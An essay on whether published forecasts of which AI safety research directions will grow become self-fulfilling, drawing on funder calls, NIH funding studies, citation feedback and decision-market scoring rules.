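Favor is unusually susceptible to self-fulfilling forecasts because it consists of what people choose to do. If enough researchers believe that the number of papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) will grow, and start writing them, the number will grow. A forecast has less influence on whether an SAE detects harmful requests better than a linear probe, because that depends on the models and the data.

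A paper count can't distinguish a research direction's popularity from the truth of its claims, because it includes critical papers and a popular claim attracts more people to test it. A forecast of many SAE papers in 2025 would have been right, but that would not have made the central hope behind them any more likely to be true.

Adding researchers can even make a false claim look better supported. Suppose a method has no real advantage, but each team that tests it has a 5% chance of finding an apparent one by luck. If 20 teams test it independently, the chance that at least one finds an apparent advantage is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If teams publish their successes and drop their failures, the literature will look encouraging. Replications and fair comparisons with simpler methods can correct this, but they take time.

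Forecasts about results fall between these cases. A prediction that someone will find a useful version of a method within five years can attract people to the search and so help it succeed, but only if a useful version exists. The extra effort changes how soon people find out whether one exists, and perhaps what they build, but not whether the original claim about current SAEs was correct.

### Are forecasts too obscure to matter?

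Most forecasts about AI safety research have had very few readers. Many Metaculus and Manifold questions drew a few dozen participants or fewer. If only 5% of the people whose decisions affect a direction see a forecast, and the rest don't react, a *b* of 0.4 falls to 0.02. With *a* at 6%, the accurate forecast is then 6.1% instead of 10%, so the problem almost disappears.

Even a widely read forecast may change little if it only extends a trend that everyone can see, because readers who had already drawn the same conclusion have no reason to change their plans. Much of the evidence in bibliometric forecasts is already visible to everyone, since it comes from public records of papers and citations.

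The objection is weaker when a few people control a large part of the outcome. The technical safety field is so small that a post obscure to the public could reach much of it. A single program officer could also have a large effect on a small direction. For example, a grant that led to three more control papers at the main conferences would have raised the total there by a third, from nine to twelve.

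*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, discusses "performative power", the ability to steer people through predictions. Companies with a lot of it can steer people toward more profitable outcomes. A bibliometric model on a little-read website has almost none, but a major funder that announces which directions it expects to grow has far more, because its readers want its money and it can pay for the growth itself. For most forecasts published so far, *b* is probably close to zero, but a funder's own forecast could be an exception.

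## Do funding and attention follow forecasts in practice?

There is good evidence that funding can redirect research, though it takes a lot of money, and almost no evidence that forecasts of a direction's growth affect where money goes. Such a forecast can change the direction it describes only if a funder or researcher notices it and changes plans because of it, and the new plans then change what researchers produce. This can fail if, for example, a funder reads the forecast but ignores it, or acts on it but receives no suitable applications.

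### Who notices the forecasts

Some people use lists of growing topics to argue for funding. In *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters*, Batalis, who leads biotechnology policy research at CSET, looked at 15 fast-growing research clusters in AI and biology. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded thousands of the papers. Batalis argued that cutting the agencies' funding could weaken American research in these fields.

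This shows that an analyst noticed a list and thought it would persuade people, but Batalis does not report that any official changed a budget because of it. Nobody seems to have measured whether "hot topic" lists bring people or money to the topics on them, although such a study may exist in a field that uses other terms.

### What guides safety funders

Funders of AI safety research often name the directions they want to support. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy listed 21 areas, marked some as favorites, and warned that it would hold a few others to a high bar. It encouraged applicants choosing between areas to pick one of the favorites.

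| Group | Areas | Favorites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehavior in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Open Philanthropy consulted its technical advisors and chose research areas that it thought offered high leverage. It acknowledged that the list was biased toward areas its grant evaluators knew. It relied on forecasts about AI itself but mentioned none about which research directions would grow. It issued the call for proposals partly because AI might automate most knowledge work within a few years, and partly because many current safety techniques would probably fail once AI systems far exceeded human ability.

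When Open Philanthropy did consider a method's popularity, it leaned toward less popular methods. It wanted research on finding features inside models to focus on "diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders", then the most widely studied approach. In July 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched a fund called the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and philanthropists. It also deliberately chose areas that it thought safety researchers underrated. Funders like these could make a forecast of growth partly self-defeating.

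Familiarity also influenced AISI's list, which described some areas in more detail than others largely because AISI's own teams or collaborators had worked on them. That is why many of the alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate. AISI told readers not to treat the extra detail as a sign of importance, but a long list of ready-made questions may attract applicants anyway.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, then shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The criteria did not include a topic's expected growth. For its separate Challenge Fund, UK AISI asked for research that would not happen without the grant. It later revised the Challenge Fund's priority areas to fit its own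 research agenda more closely.

Forecasts could still influence these decisions informally. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) takes on fellows through the MATS training program. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, their work can include assessing the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects, or drafting part of a future call after reviewing the literature and talking to many outsiders. To judge how neglected an area is, they have to guess how much work others will do there. A published forecast might affect that guess without anyone mentioning it in the final call.

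At least one funder has openly acted on a forecast. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which it describes as a bet that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive in a field with too few organizations. This forecast concerns the field's total funding, not which research directions will gain favor.

Researchers who plan around a funder's announcements also take a risk. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect the Alignment Project to reopen in summer 2026. The institute later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year.

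### What it costs to redirect a scientist

The best estimates of how money changes research topics come from biomedicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied grants from the NIH. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also runs competitions that each set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children.

*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning NIH funding differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. This separated the effect of the money from the quality of the applicants. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

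Myers then estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction, using three kinds of data:

- how much money each competition offered
- how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to the competition's topic
- which scientists applied

If scientists apply for grants on topics far from their current work only when those grants are larger, the extra money required indicates how reluctant they are to switch. Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, a shift that is common in the data. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large.

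According to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change, required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

Money mattered much less than how well the topic fitted a scientist's earlier work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. A targeted call therefore mainly attracts people who already work on similar topics. Similarly, Myers and Tham (2023) found that the design of grants influences who seeks funding more than it influences what recipients then do.

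Myers also found that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for their extra cost.

Changing direction is probably easier in AI safety than in biology. A biologist may have spent a decade learning the methods of one specialty, whereas a machine learning researcher can often study a new safety problem with the same models and code. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2025 call that many researchers had recently moved into safety and done impactful work. Students can also choose a safety topic before they have specialized.

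The Alignment Project drew a large number of applications given the size of its grants, which also suggests that moving into safety takes less money than NIH prices would imply, or that the call asked people to move only a short distance. It awarded about £27 million to 60 projects, an average of £450,000. At NIH prices, that would not persuade many established scientists to make a 30% change. But AISI organized its questions by discipline, so applicants could use skills they already had. For example, one grant went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI.

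### How far one funder reaches

In the three-conference dataset, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy for funding, far more than the 10 that credit the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. But those 120 papers are only about 5% of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve.

The share of safety papers with a known link to a safety organization, training program or funder fell from 56% (5 of 9) in 2019 to 16% (150 of 954) in 2026. The number of linked papers rose thirtyfold, but researchers with no known link account for most of the field's growth.

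If Open Philanthropy had moved half of its 120 papers from other directions into interpretability, interpretability's share of safety papers would have risen by less than three percentage points, from about 28% to 31%. Moving those 60 papers into dangerous-capability evaluations instead would have more than doubled that direction's total of 55.

Companies are comparably important. Google DeepMind researchers are authors on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. If every foundation acted on a forecast but no company did, much of the field's output would stay the same.

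These figures understate funders' reach in some ways. The compilers searched only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgments, and only for organizations on their own list. A foundation may also pay for a training program whose fellows never mention it, or for work that appears only on a forum. And a funded paper can start a topic that many unfunded researchers take up. The compilers suggest studying citations between papers with and without links to safety organizations, which could show how often this happens.

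The figures can also overstate a funder's influence, because some of the 120 papers would have existed without the grant.

Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic funding for AI safety is much larger than the share of conference papers it funds, since universities and companies pay for research too. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, nearly three quarters of the total for the main funders listed. The bulletin forecasts that it will give about $1 billion in 2026, but that its share would fall to a little over half because other funders are growing even faster. These totals may count some money twice because funders give to one another.

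### Do public funders pick growing topics?

Rahkovsky and colleagues forecast exceptional growth for 161 of 600 AI clusters (26.8%) and compared these forecasts with the portfolios of six large public funders. For each funder, they took the half of the clusters in which it supported the largest share of papers, then calculated what percentage of those clusters were among the 161. For a funder that ignored growth, the expected percentage is about 26.8%.

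| Funder | Share of its clusters with a forecast of exceptional growth |
|---|---|
| European Research Council | 36.2% |
| US National Science Foundation | 35.0% |
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | 30.7% |
| US National Institutes of Health | 30.0% |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | 26.7% |
| European Commission | 21.9% |

Rahkovsky and colleagues concluded that most of the funders did only slightly better than chance. That seems to understate the top two funders' results a little. Half of 600 clusters is 300, so the NSF's score corresponds to about 105 clusters with a forecast of exceptional growth, compared with about 80 expected by chance. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 25.

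The NSF's result is still weak evidence that it can spot growth early. The clusters were only forecast to grow, and in backtests the method's forecasts for AI were often wrong. The forecasting score is also higher for clusters with recent papers and papers in leading venues, so a funder that supports new work in prestigious journals would tend to match the forecasts even if it had no interest in growth.

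The comparison also shows only how closely the funders' past choices matched a later model's forecasts. It can't show whether the forecasts influenced funding, because the papers had already appeared when CSET made the forecasts.

Rahkovsky and colleagues left open whether a funder starts the growth of a research cluster or follows it. They suggested measuring what percentage of papers credit the funder at each stage of a cluster's development. A funder that supports many of the first papers and few of the later ones may have started the growth, while one whose support appears only after the number of papers has risen sharply is probably following it.

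Even when funding comes before a topic grows, it may not have caused the growth, because a funder with good judgment might support a topic just before it would have grown anyway. Missing data also make the effect of funding hard to measure, since about 83% of the papers in CSET's clusters do not list any funder.

### Feedback from citation-based prediction

Relying more on such forecasts could make it harder to find out whether they are right. CU Boulder's *The possibilities and limits of using data to predict scientific discoveries* reports that Aaron Clauset, Daniel Larremore and Roberta Sinatra warned in *Science* of feedback loops in which researchers' future opportunities depend on early luck. Clauset said that science tends to reinvest in people and subjects that have succeeded before, with no guarantee that they will again.

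Suppose two directions are equally good, but by luck one has 60 citations and the other 40. A funder divides its money in proportion to citations, and each dollar leads to the same number of new citations in either direction. The new citations will also split 60 to 40, so the lucky direction will keep its lead indefinitely. If the funder instead gives everything to the leader, and this leads to 100 new citations in a year, the totals will then be 160 and 40. A model that predicted success for the leader would look accurate in both cases, even though the directions are equally good.

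Funders can't use the data to correct this mistake, because the neglected direction never gets the money needed to show what it can do. Citations also measure only past interest. Some papers attract little interest for decades before researchers discover their importance, as happened to a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein on quantum mechanics. A funder that relied on citations would have given up on such work long before then.

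Clauset and colleagues thought preprints, workshop papers, conference talks and rejected grant proposals might support better predictions because they show what researchers are trying to do at an earlier stage. Rejected proposals would be especially useful for studying feedback because they record research that funders chose not to support. Clauset and colleagues also recommended supporting a wide variety of scientists and approaches instead of concentrating on predicting individual discoveries.

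The mechanism they warn about is plausible, but their warning is not evidence that forecasts have already narrowed AI safety research. The calls from Open Philanthropy and AISI suggest that some safety funders try to support less popular research. But hiring committees and conference reviewers may still favor popular topics.

### When one result moves everything

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a direction will grow, a foundation then funds it, and the number of papers doubles. A striking new result could have caused all three. The forecaster and the foundation may both have responded to the result, and researchers may have started follow-up work without hearing from either. The order of events therefore doesn't by itself show that the forecast attracted the money or that the money produced the papers.

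The order of events doesn't show whether forecasts influence funding or papers. Forecasts take a day to write, grants take months and papers often take longer, so a single result will tend to produce a forecast first, then funding, then papers, even if none of them affects the others.

In its 2025 funding call, for example, Open Philanthropy named practical applications of interpretability as a favorite area, but noted that there were few cases in which interpretability had beaten methods that ignore a model's internals. The call closed to new applications in April, and Google DeepMind turned toward practical tasks in its interpretability work that December. The call may not have prompted that change, since both organizations could see that interpretability had a weak practical record, and DeepMind also had disappointing results from its own tests of sparse autoencoders.

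One way to reduce the problem is to compare topics that were nearly identical except for the forecast. CSET's method forecast exceptional growth only for the 2,000 highest-scoring clusters. The clusters ranked 1,990th and 2,010th were probably very similar, but only the higher-ranked one received a positive forecast. If clusters just above the cutoff later attracted clearly more money or papers than those just below it, the published forecast might be the reason. This comparison would work only if enough people had seen the forecasts, and nobody seems to have tried it.

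### A randomized release of forecasts

An experiment could separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the news behind it:

1. A forecaster predicts the growth of many directions and stores every prediction with a date, so that nobody can change it later.
2. The forecaster pairs directions with similar forecasts, sizes and recent trends.
3. A coin toss decides which forecast in each pair to publish. The other stays secret.
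4. Researchers record who reads the published forecasts, and whether funders and applicants mention them.
5. Over the next few years, they compare grants, job openings and papers in the two groups.

New results would, on average, affect both groups equally. If directions with published forecasts of growth grew faster than those with secret ones, publication would be the likely cause. The researchers would need to analyze forecasts of growth and decline separately, because their effects could be opposite and cancel out in the average. The secret forecasts would also show how accurate the forecaster was when nobody could react.

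The two groups of directions should not compete for the same researchers. Suppose two directions each account for 10% of safety papers, and publishing a forecast for one shifts a percentage point to it from the other. Their shares become 11% and 9%, a difference of two points, although the forecast raised its own direction's share by only one. Choosing directions from separate fields would reduce this error.

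AI safety alone may be too small for the experiment. The 2025 Shallow Review divided technical safety into about 70 agendas, which would leave 35 in each group. If growth over two years typically varied between agendas by 60 percentage points (one standard deviation), the standard error of the difference between the groups would be:

60 × √(1/35 + 1/35) ≈ 14 points

Publication would have to change growth by nearly 30 points before the effect could be distinguished from chance. With 1,000 topics in each group, drawn from all of science, a change of about 5 points would be enough. Careful pairing would help in both cases.

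The result would apply only to the kind of audience that saw the forecasts. To test the effect on funders, researchers could send program officers forecasts for randomly chosen topics and see whether their grants changed.

Nobody seems to have run either version. IFP, a think tank that works on science policy, has proposed units inside US science agencies that would run randomized experiments on how the agencies award grants. A unit at the NIH, for example, could randomly choose which review panels use "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal. IFP's examples do not include forecasts, but such a unit would have the application data and review scores needed to test them.

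## Can forecasts guide funding and stay honest?

A funder can pay forecasters in ways that make honesty their best strategy, even when their forecasts determine who gets the money. Every known way has a drawback, and the best-understood one requires the funder to sometimes back the direction that looks worse.

### Bets as a way to pay for research

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), the economist Robin Hanson argued that academic institutions reward researchers for being popular instead of right. He wanted scientists to bet on disputed questions and funders to subsidize the betting.

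In one of Hanson's examples, a foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino. It spends millions subsidizing markets on the answer instead of choosing a team to fund. A laboratory notices that traders see about a 5% chance that the mass is above a certain level. It spends about $300,000 on an experiment and finds that the chance is at most 0.1%. It bets against the high mass, publishes its result, and sells its bets once the price has fallen. It makes $400,000, which more than covers the experiment.

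The subsidy goes to an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and loses money to whoever moves the price toward the right answer. Hanson (1995), in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?*, calls this an "information prize". The funder doesn't have to select or monitor teams, but it has to define a valuable result in advance. Hanson admitted that nobody knew whether this would be cheaper than other ways of funding research. The prize would suit a company better than a doctoral student, because the laboratory has to pay for the experiment before it can collect.

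### A market between two directions

Hanson's later idea, the decision market, uses prices to choose what to fund. Suppose a funder has $10 million for either direction A or direction B and opens a market on each. In three years, a panel will decide whether the funded direction has produced a method that beats simple alternatives on an agreed task.

A contract on A costs 60 cents. If the funder chooses A, the contract pays $1 if A succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the funder chooses B, it cancels all trades on A and the buyer gets the 60 cents back. The price is therefore a forecast that A has a 60% chance of success if funded. If contracts on B cost 80 cents, the funder chooses B.

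### How a false price can pay

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues show the weakness of this design with a manager who must hire one of two developers. Their numbers apply equally to research directions. The prices are 60% for A and 80% for B, and a trader believes the true chances are 70% and 80%.

An honest trader would buy A until its price reached 70% and leave B alone. The funder would then choose B and cancel the trades on A, so the trader would earn nothing. But the trader can profit by also selling B until its price falls to 65%. The funder then chooses A and cancels the trades on B, including the dishonest ones, so the false price is never checked against an outcome. The trader keeps the contracts on A, which cost less than they are worth, and the funder has backed a direction with a 70% chance of success instead of one with an 80% chance.

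Other traders could stop this by buying B at 65 cents, since they would profit if they pushed its price back above A's. The trick is therefore most likely to work just before the market closes, or when there are few other traders, as in many existing markets on safety research.

A lone forecaster has a similar incentive. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25 for the first option and 0.19 for the second, because an even chance is the hardest to predict. A forecaster paid for accuracy can therefore earn more by falsely giving the first option a 20% chance, so that the decision maker funds the second, which is more likely to fail.

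In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty the single best strategy for traders in a decision market.

### Giving every direction a chance

Chen and colleagues found a way around this result. The funder has to give every option some probability of being chosen, then divide each trader's score for the chosen option by that option's probability. They also proved that honesty can't be the uniquely best strategy if any option has no chance of being chosen.

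Suppose the funder chooses by lottery, giving the direction with the higher price a 95% chance and the other 5%. It pays traders $100,000 times the amount by which they reduce the forecast's squared error. Correcting A's price from 60% to 70% earns a trader an expected 0.10² × $100,000 = $1,000 if the funder chooses A. Lowering B's price from its true 80% to 65% costs the trader an expected 0.15² × $100,000 = $2,250 if the funder chooses B.

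| Funding rule | Expected pay for honesty | Expected pay for also lowering B to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Always fund the higher price | $0 | $1,000 |
| 95% and 5%, ordinary scores | $50 | $838 |
| 95% and 5%, scores divided by the chance of funding | $1,000 | −$1,250 |

The lottery alone isn't enough, because in the second row the false report on B costs the trader money only 5% of the time. In the third row, the funder multiplies that loss by 20, which exactly offsets its rarity.

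The lottery lowers the funder's chance of success by half a percentage point on average, which is 5% of the 10-point gap between the directions. That average is small, but about once in 20 decisions the whole $10 million goes to the direction that traders rated lower. If the prices were 90% and 20%, the average reduction would be 3.5 points.

A second drawback is that the multiplied payments expose traders and the funder to large losses. An honest trader who raises A from 60% to 70% will receive $140,000 if A wins the lottery and succeeds, but will owe $260,000 if A wins and fails. Few people would accept that risk for an expected gain of $1,000, but the mathematics assumes that traders care only about their average winnings. Cutting A's chance of funding to 1% would make these payments five times as large. The funder's worst-case loss grows in the same way. *Implementing Securities Based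 Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would pass the market creator's risk to a third party.

The funder also has to follow the lottery's result. Chen and colleagues doubted that a manager would hire the slower developer because of a random draw. A foundation's board might overrule the lottery too, and if traders expect that, they lose their incentive to be honest.

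### Paying forecasters without a lottery

A funder could instead ask one expert which direction to support and pay according to the result. If the bonus for success is $10,000, an expert who gives B an 80% chance of success and A a 70% chance would expect $8,000 from recommending B and $7,000 from recommending A. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that such payments can work without the funder choosing a direction at random. But the funder learns only which direction the expert prefers, and an expert who works on A may value the grant more than the bonus.

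*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes another option, which is to make forecasters compete by paying each one for doing better than a rival. Forecasters then no longer gain by steering money toward an easier question, because the question is easier for the rival too. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but a funder would usually consult several experts because they know different things.

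*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) uses similar competition to find which outcomes a forecast needs to distinguish. The first forecaster proposes a short list of outcomes, and the second earns a reward for splitting one of them in a way that changes the decision. A funder might learn, for example, that "success" includes both methods that companies would adopt and methods that work only on small models. Hudson and colleagues tested the idea on images of digits and on computer code, which are very different from grant decisions.

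### Why accuracy can reward steering

Even without a funding decision, a forecaster can gain by steering the outcome if people react to the forecast. Most forecasting contests use a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. This guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper publishes the chance of a bank run and its readers react. Three forecasts would be accurate once published: 10%, 60% and 90%. But in the paper's formula, a forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely, so its expected squared error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for either 10% or 90%. A forecaster scored by squared error would do best by announcing that a run is certain, which is both inaccurate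 and bad for the bank. Someone forecasting whether a research direction will collapse could have the same incentive if its researchers reacted like the depositors.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-paying forecast as close to accurate as the funder likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast. But the rewards become impractical, since the funder might have to stake millions of dollars on accuracy near a probability of two thirds and only cents near one half. No proper scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes, such as which of three research directions will have the most papers published.

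Markets do better if each trader is small, because a trader who can hardly move the price has little to gain from trying to steer the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the price should then settle near an accurate forecast. But more than one forecast can be accurate, and the price could settle near any of them, including the 90% chance of a bank run.

### Private forecasts

The simplest way to prevent students and other funders from reacting to a forecast is to keep it private. A short horizon has a similar effect. According to Boeken and colleagues, some Covid-19 forecasters predicted only the near future, before new health policies could make much difference. A forecast of next year's conference papers would mostly cover projects already under way.

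Even if a funder keeps its forecasts secret, its own grants still influence which directions gain favor, and for a large funder this may be most of the problem. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the forecaster's record and deprives the field of useful information. Hanson thought public odds would improve reporting on disputes such as the 1989 claims of cold fusion, because journalists could print the odds instead of quoting extremists on both sides. A funder could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and publication by publishing its forecasts after awarding the grants.

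### Forecasts of results

Forecasts of whether a monitoring method will catch a planted fault in an agreed test are less likely to be self-fulfilling than forecasts of the number of papers, because belief alone can't make a method work. They are also closer to what a funder wants to know. Replication markets have an encouraging record. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) took the success of a market on 21 social-science studies as proof that Hanson's idea works.

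The Simply Statistics blog post *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) disagreed. It argued that only an experiment can provide real information about a hypothesis, and that most bettors add only opinions because few will have run one. This objection is strongest for new research directions, which may have no results to examine. Traders in a replication market can at least read a finished paper and judge its methods.

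In Hanson's scheme, the subsidy is supposed to pay someone to run the experiment, so it must be about as large as the cost of the research. The small play-money markets on AI safety offer nothing close to that.

Betting on results can also create bad incentives. Hanson acknowledged that a laboratory might keep a result secret until it had placed its bets, and that someone might sabotage an experiment to protect a bet. Secrecy would be especially harmful in safety research if the laboratory had found a dangerous flaw in a system already in use.

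### Forecasts conditional on funding

In the earlier example, where a funder supports a direction only if its forecast share is below 10%, no single forecast could be right. But a pair of conditional forecasts, 13% if funded and 7% if not, is right whatever the funder does. Boeken and colleagues show that this approach works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the funding decision. It can fail if students also read the forecast and change their plans. Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, ordinary scoring rules can still reward false ones, as in the market for A and B.

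Another objection is that a conditional price may not measure the effect of funding. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such prices show correlation instead of causation. Suppose a funder will see a pilot study's results before deciding. The pilot has a 50% chance of going well, and the direction has an 80% chance of success if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If the funder supports the direction only after a good pilot, a contract conditional on funding should cost 80 cents. But a direction funded without waiting for the pilot would succeed only 50% of the time.

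Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, notes that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the problem. If a lottery decides which directions get money, a direction's funding reveals nothing about its pilot. But traders would have to bet on what happens when the lottery decides, and a funder that used the lottery for only one decision in ten would cancel 90% of the trades. Conditional forecasts are therefore most useful to a funder that is already willing to randomize.

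### Reserved money for unpopular directions

A funder could use forecasts to allocate most of its budget and reserve the rest for directions forecast to do poorly. Funding those directions would produce evidence about whether the forecasts were wrong, which might otherwise never be gathered.

A reserve could also make a lottery easier to accept, because the funder risks only a small part of its budget. Suppose it reserves $1 million of a $20 million budget for ten unpopular directions. Dividing the money equally would give each $100,000, which may be too little to test anything. A lottery for the full $1 million would give each a 10% chance of a serious trial. The funder would also know each direction's exact odds of being funded, which it needs to weight the forecasters' scores.

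The main argument against a reserve is that a pessimistic forecast may be correct, in which case the money would have achieved more elsewhere. Applicants might also describe ordinary projects as unpopular, especially if the funder relied on keywords or paper counts. A failure with $1 million wouldn't show what $10 million could have achieved. In the NIH evidence, targeted grants mainly attracted people already working on similar topics, which suggests that a reserve would be better at keeping a small direction alive than at starting a new one.

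### Can a self-fulfilling forecast be useful?

In a small field, a self-fulfilling forecast could help researchers coordinate. Suppose 12 researchers are equally willing to work on direction A or B, and each direction needs at least 10 people to build the shared software and tests needed for progress. If they split evenly, both directions fail. A trusted forecast that A will grow could lead all 12 to choose A, leaving them all better off.

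The argument is strongest when the directions are about equally good and a split would waste effort. But a forecast of growth for B would have come true just as easily, so scoring forecasters on accuracy gives them no reason to choose the better direction. If A turns out to be a mistake, nobody is left working on B. The argument also assumes that researchers need to concentrate on one direction. When nobody knows which approach will work, several small teams may be worth the lost efficiency.

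A funder can get the benefit without a forecast by announcing that it will pay for ten positions in A and explaining why. Researchers can then rely on the money, and anyone who thinks B is better can challenge the reasons.
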